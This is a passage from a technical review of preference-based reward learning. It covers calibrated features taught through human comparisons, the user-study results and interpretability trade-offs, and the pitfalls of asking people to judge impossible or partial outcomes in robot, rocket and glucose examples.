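Each φ′ᵢ is a calibrated feature that a small neural network computes from the original measurement and the rest of the state. For example, when the stove is off, the calibrated distance to it should be the same whether the arm is two steps away or ten. To train the network, a person compares two situations and says in which one the robot better respects a single concern, such as staying away from the stove, or says that there is no difference. Ordinary preference comparisons then determine the weights.

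In simulations, this method needed a tenth as many preference comparisons as earlier methods to reach the same accuracy, and with five to ten comparisons it was up to 15% more accurate. These counts exclude the 100 or 300 training questions that every method received first. The simulated users' true rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features, which suits the method.

Twelve people then taught features for carrying a sharp utensil near a person and a hot stove by answering 100 questions about each feature. They rated features trained on 25, 50 or 100 answers as significantly closer to their preferences than the original measurements. The ratings improved between 25 and 50 answers and then levelled off. Six of the 12 shared a general view of how sharpness should affect the distance from a person, but the other six described five variations, so one calibrated feature for everyone would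 misrepresent many users.

Calibrated features make a reward harder to interpret. A weight on stove distance no longer gives the value of a metre, because that value depends on a learned function of the stove's heat. The participants could inspect this function on a screen and judge whether it matched their preferences. With raw features, however, a person can't compare imagined totals such as "20 metre-seconds from the stove" without knowing whether the stove was on.

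### Judging outcomes that cannot happen

Sadigh and colleagues showed only trajectories that obeyed the vehicle's dynamics. Neither Shi and Knox nor the EARS method keeps this requirement, so their questions may describe a rocket that docks in one turn or a pandemic with no restrictions and no serious illness.

Asking people about imaginary outcomes is useful when real ones can't distinguish two weights. If every turn burns the same amount of fuel, for example, only an imaginary flight can separate the weight on time from the weight on fuel. Imaginary outcomes also let people judge disasters that nobody should cause on purpose. *Asking Smarter Questions* showed its robot's trajectories in simulation for this reason, and because a real robot with a safety filter would show only acceptable behaviour.

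The risk is that people answer a different question from the one on the screen. With unfinished runs, judges may give credit for what they expect to happen next, as in the *Montezuma's Revenge* example. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, model such a judge's score as

reward so far + expected reward from the final state

and prove that, under certain conditions, fitting both terms recovers the person's goals even when the person's expectations are wrong. A comparison of complete outcome totals should avoid this problem, since nothing happens afterwards. But a judge may still imagine details that the totals leave out. A health official who sees an uncontrolled epidemic with hardly any critical cases may suspect that hospitals are missing patients. The official's answer would then reflect unrecorded deaths as well as the listed outcomes.

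The range of outcomes in the questions also matters. A glucose run in EARS has 5,760 steps. If a feature counts the steps with dangerously low blood sugar and the program draws values from the full range, nine out of ten random draws put the patient in danger for more than a tenth of the run. A doctor can compare two such outcomes, but the answers may be a poor guide to everyday trade-offs if the harm doesn't grow in proportion to the time spent in danger. Shi and Knox suggest moving invented outcomes closer to realistic ones when people struggle with them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason meaningfully about impossible trajectories, and propose a study with domain experts.

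Under the linear model, a passenger's choice between two flights depends only on the difference between their outcomes, and such a study can test this. One question could offer a 17-turn flight with no uncomfortable accelerations or a 12-turn flight with one, both of which the rocket can fly. Another could offer six turns with none or one turn with one, neither of which the rocket can fly. The difference is the same in each pair, so a passenger with linear preferences should answer both questions the same way. If the answers differ, the researchers could add 20 turns to both options in the realistic pair. If this changes the passenger's answer to that question, the passenger's preferences aren't linear in turns. If it doesn't, the impossibility of the other pair becomes a more likely explanation for the original difference in answers.
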